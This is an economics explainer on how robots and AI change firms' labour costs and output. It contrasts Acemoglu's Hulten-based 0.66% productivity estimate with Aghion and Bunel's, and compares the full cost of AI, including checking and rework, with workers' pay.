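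The Danish figures are close to those in the worked example. If the elasticity of demand is 4 and prices fall in line with costs, a 20% rise in revenue implies that costs fell by about 6% and that the firms produced about 27% more. Without the extra output, their wage bills would have been about 15% lower. The robots probably cut costs enough to take the firms that bought them past the point at which the wage bill recovers.

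This reading assumes that the robots caused the growth. Restrepo cautions that firms that buy robots may already have been growing faster than their competitors, or may buy them when demand is high. Export prices offer a partial check, since a firm with a surge in orders has little reason to charge less. Acemoglu and colleagues found that French exporters with robots cut their prices by 5.7% relative to other exporters when firms were weighted by employment. Without weighting, the fall was 0.9%, too small to distinguish from zero. So part of the growth in employment may well reflect which firms bought robots rather than the robots' effects. The fall in the labour share is harder to explain this way, because strong demand alone should raise wages and sales by more similar proportions.

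Some investments in machinery increase a firm's sales without lowering its labour share. Restrepo reviews three studies that found this, covering tax breaks for investment in the United States, subsidies for equipment in Finland and imported machinery in France. He suggests that these firms displaced nobody because they were mostly improving or adding to machines they already had, or making new products. The Finnish subsidies did lead firms to buy machinery for new products. But the explanation would be circular if economists classed an investment as automation only when the labour share fell, because no study could then contradict the model's prediction. They need to establish separately what the machines did, as Humlum could by looking at the pay of welders and assemblers.

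### What happened to competitors and to workers

Much of the growth at firms with robots came at the expense of firms without them. In France, when robot users' share of a firm's markets rose by 10 percentage points, the firm's employment fell by 2.5%. Its labour share did not change, as the model predicts for a firm that loses customers but automates nothing. *Robots and firms*, a VoxEU summary of the Spanish research for a general audience, reports that firms without robots lose 10% of their jobs when robot users' share of their industry's sales rises from zero to half.

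Acemoglu and colleagues added up the job gains and losses in French manufacturing. Firms that bought robots employed about a fifth of the sector's workers, and hiring at these firms raised total manufacturing employment by 0.7%. Job losses at their competitors lowered it by 3.9%, for a net fall of 3.2%. Under other assumptions, the net fall ranges from 1.2% to 4.1%. None of these figures includes jobs that cheaper manufactured goods may have created in other industries.

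The size of the firms that automate also affects the overall labour share. Between 2010 and 2015, the average French manufacturer's labour share rose slightly, but the share for manufacturing as a whole fell by 0.93 percentage points. Robot buyers account for about four fifths of the gap between these two changes. The 1% of firms that bought robots were mostly large, and they grew further as their own labour shares fell.

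The Dutch study followed individual workers. After a firm adopted robots, its blue-collar workers in routine jobs earned 5.4% less, while its other workers earned 3.4% more. Part of this gap existed before adoption, because the firms that later bought robots already employed people with higher earning potential in the jobs that robots could not do. When Acemoglu and colleagues compared each worker's pay with their own pay at other times, the loss shrank to 1% and the gain to 1.5%. Workers in routine jobs also became less likely to stay employed.

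AI may give early adopters a shorter lead than robots did. Danish firms that bought robots spent about $600,000 on them on average, and small French firms rarely bought any. An AI subscription costs far less, so rivals can follow within months. If they do, the effect on a firm's wage bill will soon depend on the elasticity of demand for the whole industry's output rather than for the firm's own, and a wage bill that recovered at first could fall again.

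### AI at large American firms, 2014–2023

*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) looks for the same opposing effects inside firms that adopted AI. It uses 58 million LinkedIn profiles and 14 million job advertisements from US-listed companies. Most of the AI in the data predates generative AI and was used for tasks such as forecasting sales or detecting fraud.

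The researchers first found employees who had built or installed AI systems, and used a language model to extract what each system did from the employee's job description. This yielded more than a million uses of AI. They then compared the wording of each use with that of about 20,000 tasks in the O*NET database, and counted a task as exposed to a use if the match was among the closest 5%. The same occupation can therefore be more exposed at one company than at another. At JPMorgan Chase, for example, fraud detection and financial forecasting overlapped most with the work of accountants and financial specialists, whereas Walmart's pricing and supply-chain systems overlapped with the work of buyers.

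Similar wording might mean that AI helps with a task or that it replaces the person doing it. To find out which, the researchers looked at the skills firms asked for in later job advertisements. When a task's exposure was one standard deviation higher, demand for the related skills fell by about 2% over five years, relative to other tasks in the same occupation at the same firm. This suggests that AI mostly replaced labour in these tasks, although the effect is small.

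They then separated an occupation's average exposure across its tasks from how concentrated that exposure is in a few of them. A customer-service chatbot can affect nearly everything a service agent does, leaving the agent little other work to move to. Expense-report software takes over one chore and frees the employee for the rest of the job, so it may even make the employee more worth hiring.

Large and profitable companies adopt more AI and also tend to grow more slowly, so a simple comparison of firms would be misleading. Hampole and colleagues therefore used differences in where firms had recruited graduates between 2005 and 2009. State Street, a Boston bank, had hired mainly from New England universities, while its competitor BNY Mellon had hired from Pennsylvania, New York and New Jersey. If one group of universities later produced more AI specialists, the bank that already recruited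 there could adopt AI more easily, for reasons that had little to do with its own prospects. The results were only slightly weaker when the researchers left out high-tech industries, the 50 universities that produced the most AI workers and the 50 firms that employed the most.

| One standard deviation more of | Effect over five years |
|---|---|
| Average exposure of an occupation's tasks | Employment in the occupation 14.5% lower, relative to the firm's other occupations |
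| Concentration of exposure in a few tasks | Employment in the occupation 7.5% higher, relative to the firm's other occupations |
| AI adoption by the firm as a whole | Revenue 9.7 points and employment 6.8 points higher |

The first two effects partly cancel, because occupations with high average exposure also tend to have concentrated exposure. Within firms, jobs near the 90th percentile of pay lost about 2.8% of their employment over five years through direct substitution, but only about 1.5% once Hampole and colleagues allowed for concentration. Faster growth at firms that adopted AI more than made up for the remaining loss, so the highly paid jobs most exposed to AI slightly increased their share of total employment. Across the middle 60% of the pay distribution, the net effect was close to zero.

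Employment in some occupations fell relative to the average even though AI could do hardly any of their work. In food preparation and serving, it fell by 4.6%, mainly because restaurants and caterers rarely adopted AI and grew more slowly than firms that did. Business and financial occupations saw a relative fall of 2.2% because AI replaced people in many of their tasks. All these figures are relative because the method removes anything that affected every job in a given year, so they cannot show whether AI raised or lowered total employment.

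The study measures jobs but not pay, so we can only infer the effect on the wage bill. If pay per worker did not change, a firm with one standard deviation more AI had a wage bill about 7% larger after five years, and spent about 3% less on labour for each dollar of revenue. These firms also built their AI with their own specialists, which gave them an advantage that competitors could not simply buy. That advantage is weaker for a firm that rents the same generative AI model as its competitors.

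## How large are the savings that the model predicts from AI?

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu predicts that AI will raise total factor productivity (TFP), which is output for a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. His formula uses only two figures, the share of the economy's spending that goes to tasks AI affects and how much cheaper those tasks become. This means he does not have to trace how savings on thousands of separate tasks change prices and demand elsewhere. Other economists have put different figures into the same formula and arrived at a gain ten times as large.

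### Hulten's theorem

The formula comes from Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. The gain in TFP is each task's share of spending multiplied by the percentage fall in its cost, added up over all the tasks. For example, if 5% of all spending on production goes on processing invoices and AI makes each invoice 10% cheaper to process, firms save 0.5% of their total costs when they process as many invoices as before. The labour and capital this frees can produce about 0.5% more goods and services, so TFP rises by about 0.5%.

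Firms will process more invoices once the task is cheaper, and they will rearrange other work around it. But these adjustments add little to the savings if the change in price is small. Firms that keep their costs as low as possible have already balanced their spending across tasks, so moving a dollar from one task to another would have saved them nothing before AI, and it saves them very little after a small change in prices.

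In symbols, let C be the cost of a unit of output, p(z) the price of task z, and s(z) the share of total cost that goes to task z. If p(z) falls by 1%, C falls by s(z) times 1%. For small changes in many prices at once,

percentage fall in C = sum over all tasks of s(z) × percentage fall in p(z)

If wages and the price of capital stay the same, a 1% fall in C means that the same labour and capital can produce about 1% more. So if the affected tasks make up a share S of GDP, and their cost falls by c on average,

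TFP gain = S × c

The overall cost saving, c, is the labour-cost saving multiplied by labour's share of the cost.

The formula does not include σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. σ strongly affects wages and the labour share, but it has very little effect on a productivity gain of this size. If tasks that make up 4.6% of costs become 14.4% cheaper, the formula gives a gain of 0.66%. The exact gain, calculated from the model's production function, is 0.67% if σ is 0, 0.69% if it is 0.5, and 0.72% if it is 1.

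The formula also gives the same result whether AI replaces workers in a task or helps them with it. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which AI affects 30% of work and firms use it for 40% of that work, cutting its cost by about 36%, or 0.45 on the paper's logarithmic scale. Labour receives 60% of income, so the formula gives a TFP increase of 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or 3.2%. The paper's exact solution is 2.9%.

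How much of this gain goes to wages depends on the supply of capital. In the example, wages rise by about 5.5% if the price of capital stays the same, but by only 1.9% if it rises by 4.6%.

The formula also cannot show how far a firm's labour costs fall, because AI adds the same amount to TFP whether it helps a clerk with a task or takes the task over, if the task's cost falls equally either way.

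### From 20% of tasks to a gain of 0.66%

Acemoglu's estimate multiplies four inputs.

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI, as a share of GDP | 20% |
| Share of those tasks in which using AI would be profitable | 23% |
| **Affected tasks** (20% × 23%) | **4.6%** |
| Labour-cost saving on an affected task | 27% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 0.535 |
| **Overall cost saving** (27% × 0.535) | **14.4%** |
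| **TFP gain over ten years** (4.6% × 14.4%) | **0.66%** |

A task counts as exposed if AI could do it or speed it up, whatever the cost. The second step rules out most exposed tasks. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision (software that interprets images) by Svanberg and colleagues, who compared the cost of such systems with the pay of the people who do the work now.

The 27% is the average of the gains found in two experiments, 40% in professional writing and 14% in customer support. These figures measure how much workers produce in a given time, so the price of the AI must still be subtracted from the saving. Acemoglu then multiplies by labour's share of costs, since saving a clerk's time does not reduce the cost of the office. An April 2024 draft of *The simple macroeconomics of AI* had a slightly higher result, 0.71%, which matches a labour share of 0.57.

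A labour-cost saving of 27% is close to the roughly 30% that Acemoglu and Restrepo have used for industrial robots, so it is not especially pessimistic. The total is small mainly because AI affects less than a twentieth of the economy.

In the United States, where GDP is roughly $30 trillion a year, a gain of 0.66% is worth about $200 billion a year by the end of the decade. For labour costs, it is more direct to multiply the 4.6% share of tasks affected by the 27% average labour saving on those tasks, which gives 1.2%. If the affected tasks use as much labour as other tasks and wages do not change, the average firm would need 1.2% less labour for the same output. On a wage bill of $10 million, that is about $120,000 a year, before paying for the AI.

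Most firms' savings differ from the average, however. In the example of the bookkeeping firm, posting made up half the cost of a set of accounts, and labour made up two thirds of the cost of posting. If AI saves 27% of the labour in posting, the cost of a set falls by 9%, nearly fourteen times the figure for the whole economy. A roofing contractor might save almost nothing. The total can therefore be small even if firms that mostly process text and records save a lot.

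Acemoglu also calculates higher and lower estimates. The gain rises to 0.89% when he includes an experiment in which programmers finished a coding task 55.8% faster with AI. He leaves this experiment out of his main estimate because it tested a narrowly defined task.

Acemoglu also argues that his 0.66% estimate may be too high. The experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn, and AI will probably save less on hard ones. Allowing for hard tasks lowers the estimated gain to 0.53%. The gain would fall by this much if, for example, just over a quarter of the affected tasks were hard to learn and AI saved a quarter as much on them as on the easy ones.

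GDP rises by more than TFP, because firms invest more when production becomes more profitable. Suppose capital grows at the same rate as GDP and receives 43% of income. Then

growth in GDP = TFP gain + 0.43 × growth in GDP

so GDP grows by the TFP gain divided by 0.57. This turns 0.53% and 0.66% into 0.93% and 1.16% over ten years, which is Acemoglu's range if AI leads to a modest rise in investment. With a large investment boom, his range is 1.4% to 1.56%. The difference between these figures and the TFP gain is output from additional machines and buildings, and it does not represent a further saving on any task.

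Acemoglu writes "no more than" 0.66% because he considers the inputs generous. The theorem sets no such limit, so the estimate's accuracy depends on the four figures that go into it, the first of which is based on people's opinions of what AI could do.

### How researchers rated exposure

The 20% comes from ratings in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They took 19,265 tasks and 2,087 broader work activities from the O*NET database, covering 1,016 US occupations. For each one, they asked whether a large language model, the kind of AI that ChatGPT uses, could at least halve the time a worker of average skill needs, without loss of quality. They counted quality as equal if the recipient would not notice or care that AI had helped.

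The raters gave each task one of three main labels. A task is *directly exposed* if a chatbot alone could halve the time it takes, as with translating a text or summarising a medium-length document. It is *exposed with software* if a chatbot alone could not do this but "it is easy to imagine" additional software that would make it possible, such as a program that searches a firm's own records. All other tasks are *not exposed*. The raters had a separate label for tasks that require the AI to read or create images, but the analysis counts these as exposed with software.

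The researchers rated many of the tasks and activities themselves, and people who had previously reviewed the output of OpenAI's models rated the rest. GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, then rated every task separately.

| Share of all tasks | Human raters | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Directly exposed | 15% | 14% |
| Directly exposed, plus half of those exposed with software | 31% | 35% |
| Directly exposed, plus all of those exposed with software | 47% | 56% |

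In Acemoglu's calculation, exposed tasks make up 19.9% of all tasks, weighted by their contribution to GDP. This share lies between the first two rows. The estimates differ far more between rows than between human and machine raters. According to the human ratings, 3% of US workers are in jobs where a chatbot alone would expose more than half of the tasks, and this rises to 49% with additional software and image tools.

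People and GPT-4 agreed only weakly on which tasks are directly exposed, with a correlation of 0.22 between their ratings. They gave the same answer for 81% of tasks, but they would have agreed on about 75% even if each had picked about 15% of the tasks at random, because most tasks would be on neither list. They agreed much better on the broadest measure, with a correlation of 0.65. So the ratings are more reliable on whether AI could ever help with a task than on whether a chatbot can already do so alone.

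Some of the raters' examples show how much a rating leaves out. Negotiating a contract counts as exposed with software, because each side could write down its position and let a language model settle the dispute. But many people would have to accept this way of negotiating, as the explanation given with the example acknowledges. Prescribing allergy medicine has the same label, although a doctor would still have to decide. Eloundou and colleagues also acknowledge that their raters knew AI well but had no experience in most of the occupations.

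With a cut-off of 50%, the formula excludes any task that AI speeds up by less than that, even by 45%. It therefore misses small savings, even when they are spread over many tasks. In a hypothetical case, another 30% of the economy's tasks fall just short of the cut-off, using AI is profitable in 23% of them, and it saves a fifth of the labour in those. Including these savings would add 0.74% to TFP, more than doubling Acemoglu's estimate.

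The cut-off also fits awkwardly with the 27%. The calculation includes tasks because raters thought AI could at least halve the time they take, but the formula then assumes a saving of about a quarter. If the raters were right, the gain would be at least 1.2% instead of 0.66%. There is good reason to prefer 27%, because it comes from measuring people at work. Eloundou and colleagues also expected real savings to fall short of their ratings, which is partly why they set a high cut-off. Still, the experiments measured early AI tools, so 27% may be too low for the tasks that current systems do best.

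The ratings are also out of date. They assume a model that can take in no more than 2,000 words at a time and has no information about the past year unless the user supplies it. Current systems can process far longer documents, search the web and carry out long sequences of steps. The 20% figure is now almost certainly too low an estimate of the share of the economy's work that AI can do. It is much less clear how much of the additional work would be cheaper for firms to do with AI.

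### The same formula with different inputs

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use Acemoglu's formula but take their inputs from a wider set of studies. They estimate a gain of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, compared with Acemoglu's 0.07. Their central estimate adds up to 6.8% over ten years.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel, lowest | Aghion and Bunel, central | Aghion and Bunel, highest |
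|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks | 20% | 18.5% | 60% | 68% |
| Of which profitable | 23% | 23% | 50% | 80% |
| Labour-cost saving | 27% | 27% | 40% | 40% |
| Labour's share | 0.535 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| TFP gain, percentage points a year | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 1.24 |

The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator for the formula, compares the two sets of inputs. Aghion and Bunel's central figure for exposure is three times Acemoglu's, their profitable share is 2.2 times his, and their labour-cost saving is 1.5 times his. Multiplied together, these differences make their result about ten times as large as his.

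Aghion and Bunel's figure for exposure, 60%, is the hardest to accept. They cite two studies that rate tasks and put exposure at 19.9% and 18.5%. The 60% comes from a third study, by Pizzinelli and colleagues, which rates the abilities that jobs require. It is also not a share of GDP, though Aghion and Bunel assume that the GDP share would be similar, provided exposed tasks are not concentrated in a few industries. Even if it is similar, AI may share some ability with a worker without being able to halve the time a task takes, so the 60% probably includes many tasks with small savings, and multiplying it by a saving of 40% is generous.

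Aghion and Bunel have a stronger case on profitability. Acemoglu's figure of 23% for the share of exposed tasks that are profitable to automate reflects the cost of computer vision at the time of the study behind it. Using it for a ten-year forecast in effect assumes that AI will not become cheaper. Aghion and Bunel let computing costs fall by 22% a year, in line with recent experience, which raises the profitable share to about 50% after ten years. If costs halved every year, the share would reach about 80%.

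The difference in labour-cost savings comes from two choices. Aghion and Bunel include the experiment with programmers, and for customer support they use the 25% gain that staff reached after some months with the AI, instead of the 14% from the first month. The later figure seems the better guide to a whole decade. But they treat a 25% rise in output per worker as a 25% fall in labour costs, although an agent who handles 25% more enquiries an hour costs only 20% less per enquiry.

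Aghion and Bunel also make a forecast that isn't based on tasks. If AI has the same effect as electricity had in Europe in the 1920s, productivity will grow by an extra 1.3 percentage points a year. If it resembles the spread of computers and the internet in the United States from the mid-1990s, the extra growth will be 0.8 points a year. Gains of this size have happened before, but the forecast is not evidence that AI will repeat them, because it assumes that AI will.

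Most estimates from related models lie between Acemoglu's figure and Aghion and Bunel's central one. *Miracle or Myth*, a study for the OECD, estimates a TFP gain of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year. It combines exposure to AI, measured gains from using it and likely adoption in a model where industries buy from one another. Korinek and colleagues, whose work Anthropic's research institute published in September 2026, present three scenarios for the period up to 2030 without assigning them probabilities.

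| Scenario to 2030 | Share of people's tasks that AI affects | Share of cases in which firms use it | Fall in cost per case | TFP gain | GDP compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 20% | 26% | 0.7% | +1.6% |
| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 36% | 3.1% | +8.3% |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 55% | 13.4% | +32% |

The modest scenario has almost the same inputs as Acemoglu's estimate and reaches almost the same gain, but in six years instead of ten. In the extreme scenario, firms use AI for 30% of all the work people do, and AI cuts the cost of that work by more than half. Each of the three inputs is at most about three times its value in the modest scenario, but the gain is nineteen times as large.

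Extra investment makes GDP rise by more than TFP, as in Acemoglu's calculation, so a forecast that AI will raise GDP by 8% does not mean that AI will make production 8% cheaper.

### Which input moves the result most?

The following table shows how the formula's results change when one or more of Acemoglu's inputs change and the rest stay the same. The new values are illustrative and are not forecasts. The last column shows how much firms' labour costs would fall for the same output if wages stayed the same and the affected tasks used as much labour as other tasks.

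| | Exposed | Profitable | Labour-cost saving | TFP gain over ten years | Fall in labour cost for the same output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% | 1.2% |
| More exposed tasks are profitable | 20% | **50%** | 27% | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| AI saves more labour in each task | 20% | 23% | **60%** | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| Both | 20% | **50%** | **60%** | 3.2% | 6.0% |
| AI could help with more tasks | **60%** | 23% | 27% | 2.0% | 3.7% |
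| All three | **60%** | **50%** | **60%** | 9.6% | 18% |

Because the formula multiplies its inputs, doubling any of them doubles the result, but they differ in how far they could plausibly move. Labour's share has the least room to rise, since the gain would not quite double even if the tasks needed nothing but labour. The labour-cost saving could rise from 27% to at most 100%, a factor of 3.7, and the profitable share could rise by a factor of 4.3. Exposure has the most room, and published figures for it also differ the most, from 18.5% to 68%. The difference in exposure accounts for nearly half of the gap between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's, measured on a logarithmic scale so that the contributions add up.

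Exposure and profitability are hard to change separately, though, because a broader definition of exposure brings in tasks that AI does less well, and using AI will be profitable in a smaller fraction of those. Raising exposure to 60% while leaving the profitable share at 23% may therefore already overstate the gain. Multiplying the two gives the share of the economy in which firms save money by using AI, which is easier to interpret. This share is 4.6% in Acemoglu's estimate and 30% in Aghion and Bunel's central case, and most of their disagreement is about this figure.

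Early reports from firms suggest that the predicted 0.66% over a decade is too low. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 financial executives, mostly in late 2025, and asked how AI had changed their firms' revenue and employment. The answers imply that AI raised revenue per worker in 2025 by about 0.8% in finance and other highly skilled services, and by about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and less skilled services. The executives expected the gains to roughly double in 2026.

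Acemoglu's GDP figure is the closest comparison because revenue per worker, like GDP, includes the effect of additional capital. If his 1.16% is the gain over ten years, these firms reported between a third and two thirds of that gain in a single year.

But revenue per worker can rise without any task becoming cheaper. Baslandze and colleagues found the largest gains at firms that invested in AI to improve their products or reach more customers. Cutting costs was a weaker motive for investing. If some of those customers came from competitors, the gains at these firms overstate the gain to the economy, just as hiring at French firms with robots overstated robots' effect on total employment.

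## When is AI cheaper than paying a worker?

A firm saves money by automating a task only if the AI costs less than the pay it replaces, including the cost of setting it up, checking its work and correcting its mistakes. Acemoglu's forecast assumes that AI is cheaper for 23% of the work it could do. The figure comes from *Beyond AI Exposure* by Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), which covers only computer vision and uses prices from 2022 and 2023.

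### How accurate does the system have to be?

Svanberg and colleagues found 420 tasks in the O*NET database that software could do by interpreting images, such as checking that trays contain the right items. They asked people familiar with each job how accurate a worker has to be, then estimated the cost of a system at least that accurate.

Accuracy is expensive because a vision system learns from labelled images, and each improvement takes far more of them than the last. Svanberg and colleagues use a formula in which halving the error rate requires roughly 300 times as much data. The formula comes from experiments in which no system was more than 95% accurate. About 40% of the tasks need higher accuracy, so the cost estimates for those tasks are extrapolations.

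The firm must also pay engineers. Svanberg and colleagues assume that, for every task, this costs $1,765,000 to build the system and $242,840 a year to maintain it. Both figures come from a single forecasting project that did not involve images. Computing power to run the finished system costs only about 40 cents an hour.

The researchers compare these costs with the pay for the time that the firm's workers spend on the task. They count costs and savings over five years, discounting later amounts by 5% a year. If each firm has to build its own systems, the tasks worth automating account for 23% of the pay for vision work. That is only 0.4% of all pay in US businesses, because vision work makes up 1.6% of the total.

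### Why a small bakery keeps its bakers

Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery with five bakers who earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their work checking that ingredients are fresh. A camera and software could do this. The bakery would save at most $14,400 a year, or about $65,000 over five years after discounting. The engineers alone would cost $2.9 million over the same period. If $48,000 is the full cost of employing a baker, the bakery would need about 220 bakers for the system to pay for itself.

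An hour of the machine's time costs 40 cents and an hour of a baker's costs $24, but the bakers keep the task because the bakery has too little of it to spread the machine's fixed costs over. Svanberg and colleagues use the term "minimum viable scale" for the amount of work at which the machine and the bakers cost the same.

Few firms are large enough for AI to be cheaper than workers for most vision work. A firm with 5,000 employees is larger than 99.9% of US firms, but it could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. Even for a firm the size of Walmart, people would still be cheaper for about 15% of that work.

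Suppose data and computing were free, and the firm needed only a small team of engineers, costing $165,000 up front and $122,840 a year after that. The share worth automating would rise from 23% to only 49%, and the bakery would still need about 55 bakers.

Svanberg and colleagues project that the cost of a whole computer vision system must fall by about 90% before half of vision tasks, measured by the wages paid for them, are worth automating. Aghion and Bunel expect this to take about ten years, but they in effect assume that the whole cost falls as fast as the price of computing. Much of the cost is for engineers and data, which may not become cheaper as quickly.

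### Sharing one system among many firms

If 100 such bakeries shared a system, each would pay about $29,000 for engineering over five years, less than half of the $65,000 it could save. Svanberg and colleagues call this AI-as-a-service. They estimate that tasks accounting for 88% of vision pay would be worth automating if a single system did each task for the whole United States, and that sharing within industries would achieve most of this. Using 88% instead of 23% in Acemoglu's formula would raise the predicted gain in TFP from 0.66% to about 2.5%.

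However, the 88% figure is based on comparing wages with the cost of building and running the system, which may be much less than the price a supplier charges. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary by some of the same researchers, adds the condition that suppliers keep prices at competitive levels. It also warns that high fixed costs could leave some markets with only one supplier. That supplier could charge each bakery almost $65,000, so the bakery would save almost nothing even though its bakers no longer checked ingredients.

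Some tasks also differ too much between firms for one system to do them all. In one of Svanberg and colleagues' case studies, a manufacturer wanted software to identify its parts from customers' photographs of broken ones. An outside supplier is unlikely to have enough pictures of those parts to train it. Software that finds broken bones in X-rays may be no use for finding cancer in ultrasound images, although O*NET lists both under the same task.

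### Automating part of a task

Svanberg and colleagues consider only systems that replace the worker in a task completely. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, let firms stop part-way. Some of the researchers worked on both studies, and the tasks are the same. If a share δ of a task depends on sight, and AI replaces a share r of the labour in that part, then

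cost of the task = (1 − δ × r) × original labour cost + cost of the AI

A more accurate system raises r but costs more. To measure how quickly accuracy improves, Li and colleagues trained an image-recognition model in 80 different set-ups. They estimate that for a yes-or-no question, a small system can replace 80% of the labour, while one with four times the data, five times as many training steps and a model 20 times as large can replace 91%. For sorting images into 500 categories, they estimate that the same expansion raises the share from 35% to 75%.

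Suppose a firm spends $100,000 on a yes-or-no task, 80% of which is visual, and the small system costs $20,000 and the larger one $35,000. (These costs are invented.) The small system saves $64,000 of labour, which reduces the firm's total cost to $56,000. The larger one saves another $8,800 of labour but costs $15,000 more, so the firm does better to buy the small one and leave the difficult cases to people.

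Li and colleagues find that if each firm builds its own systems, AI would replace labour worth 10.8% of the pay for vision work. This is less than half of the earlier 23%, but the two figures are not quite comparable. The 23% is the pay for tasks that firms would hand over completely, whereas the 10.8% covers only the labour that AI replaces, and a firm may choose to replace less labour if that makes the system much cheaper. Li and colleagues also made new cost estimates and divided many tasks into separate problems. For example, they split a truck driver's inspection of a vehicle into about 20 questions, such as whether there is enough oil. Almost all of the automation would be in very large firms, and fewer than one firm in 10,000 would automate anything.

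Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the best choice even in the long run. Their figures support this when firms build their own systems, since partial automation then accounts for 8.4 of the 10.8 percentage points. The figures are evidence against it when firms share systems.

| Who shares a system | Share of vision pay that AI would replace |
|---|---|
| Nobody outside the firm | 10.8% |
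| Firms in the same narrowly defined industry | 96.7% |
| The whole US economy | 99.6% |

If firms across the whole economy shared AI systems, 95.8% of pay for visual tasks would be in work that AI takes over completely, and only 3.8% in work that it partly automates. Even when systems are shared only within an industry, the ones that automate part of a task do 93% of its visual work on average. Partial automation therefore happens mainly because firms pay for accuracy on their own. One exception is identifying animal species, where a system has to choose between about 260 categories. Zoologists would keep more than a quarter of that work even if their whole industry shared the system.

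Another of the paper's main results is that vision systems could replace work that accounts for less than 4% of all US pay, which agrees with its detailed figures. But the share is low mostly because looking at things is a small part of people's work, so we can infer almost nothing from it about AI that reads and writes.

### What a language model charges for a task

A general-purpose language model is already a shared system, because its developer pays to train it and customers pay for what they use. Thompson, who co-wrote both vision studies, accepts in *We lead MIT's FutureTech program on the economics of AI* (Saccocio and Thompson, 2026) that this lowers the fixed cost that kept small firms from using computer vision. A corner bakery that can't afford its own inspection system can use a language model to read its invoices.

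Using AI can cost very little, even for difficult work. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems that would each typically take a world expert about a day or less. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of them for $116 in total.

The table shows results for four of the five agents when they could search the web. The last column adds an illustrative $50 per answer for a physicist to spend an hour checking it, assuming the check finds every mistake.

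| | Problems solved, out of 50 | AI cost per problem | AI cost per correct answer | Cost per correct answer with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | $2.33 | $2.37 | $53 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | $4.81 | $5.23 | $60 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | $1.90 | $2.79 | $76 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | $0.75 | $1.39 | $94 |

DeepSeek's model is the cheapest way to get a correct answer if the cost of having the physicist check its answers is left out, but the most expensive once that cost is included. This is because the physicist spends nearly half the time checking answers that turn out to be wrong. A firm that chooses a model by price alone may therefore spend more on labour.

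An hour of checking may also be too little. Chandra and colleagues first marked several of Astra's answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions. If checking an answer takes as long as doing the calculation, the firm saves no labour by using the AI.

For simpler work, AI costs only cents per task. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), the most accurate models got 82.5% of answers right for less than 25 cents a task, and a small Google model got 78% right for 3 cents. The better models cost up to eight times as much and got 4.5 more answers right in every hundred, so each additional correct answer cost at most about $5. That is worth paying if a worker on $30 an hour would take more than ten minutes to find and correct a mistake.

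*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026) compares people and AI agents on longer tasks with office software. People did the best work, but they cost far more and took much longer. The human cost is what a person would charge for the task, while the AI cost is only the model's usage charge and leaves out the cost of bringing the AI's work up to the human standard.

### Checking, mistakes and setting up

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers grade the output of 41 language models on more than 6,000 tasks that consist at least partly of text. The workers judged that a manager would accept 60% of the output without changes, though only 50% was as good as an average worker's and 27% was better. The share that needed no changes ranged from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair. For tasks that take people an hour and a half,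 the share rose for the leading models from about 60% in mid-2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If it has continued to rise at the same pace, it is now around 80%.

Saccocio and Thompson conclude from these results that firms should judge AI by its full cost per task, including review and correction. A simple way to calculate this is to suppose that somebody checks every piece of work and does it again from the beginning if it is not good enough:

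full cost = price of the AI + cost of checking + (1 − q) × cost of a worker doing the task

The AI is cheaper than the worker if its price plus the cost of checking its work is less than q times the cost of the worker, where q is the share of the AI's work that is usable.

For example, a task that takes a worker 90 minutes at $30 an hour costs $45. Suppose using AI for the task costs $1 and checking its output takes 15 minutes.

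| Usable share (q) | AI | Checking | Doing bad work again | Full cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $1 | $7.50 | $18.00 | $26.50 | 41% |
| 80% | $1 | $7.50 | $9.00 | $17.50 | 61% |
| 95% | $1 | $7.50 | $2.25 | $10.75 | 76% |

At 80%, the AI would still be cheaper than the worker even if each check took 69 minutes. Almost all of the remaining cost is labour, so a free AI would save only another dollar. The example is a little pessimistic, because the workers in Mertens and colleagues' study rated some of the unacceptable output as useful after editing. It also assumes that checks catch everything, which is optimistic.

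The large saving comes when the firm can stop checking the AI's work. At 95% accuracy, skipping the check would save $9.75 a task but let through one mistake in every twenty tasks, so it pays only if the average mistake costs the firm less than $195. At 99% accuracy, the limit is about $800. A wrong heading in an internal memo costs less than that, but a wrong figure in a tax return could cost much more. This is a good reason to take seriously Saccocio and Thompson's claim that going from "usually right" to "reliably right" is often the most expensive step.

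Li and colleagues also expect workers and AI to share most tasks. This is less certain, because a firm with its own vision system pays for better accuracy itself, while a language model's developer pays for improvements that every customer gets. In that case, their own model predicts almost complete automation. People would mainly keep tasks where the AI lacks knowledge that only the firm has, or where mistakes are both costly and hard to notice.

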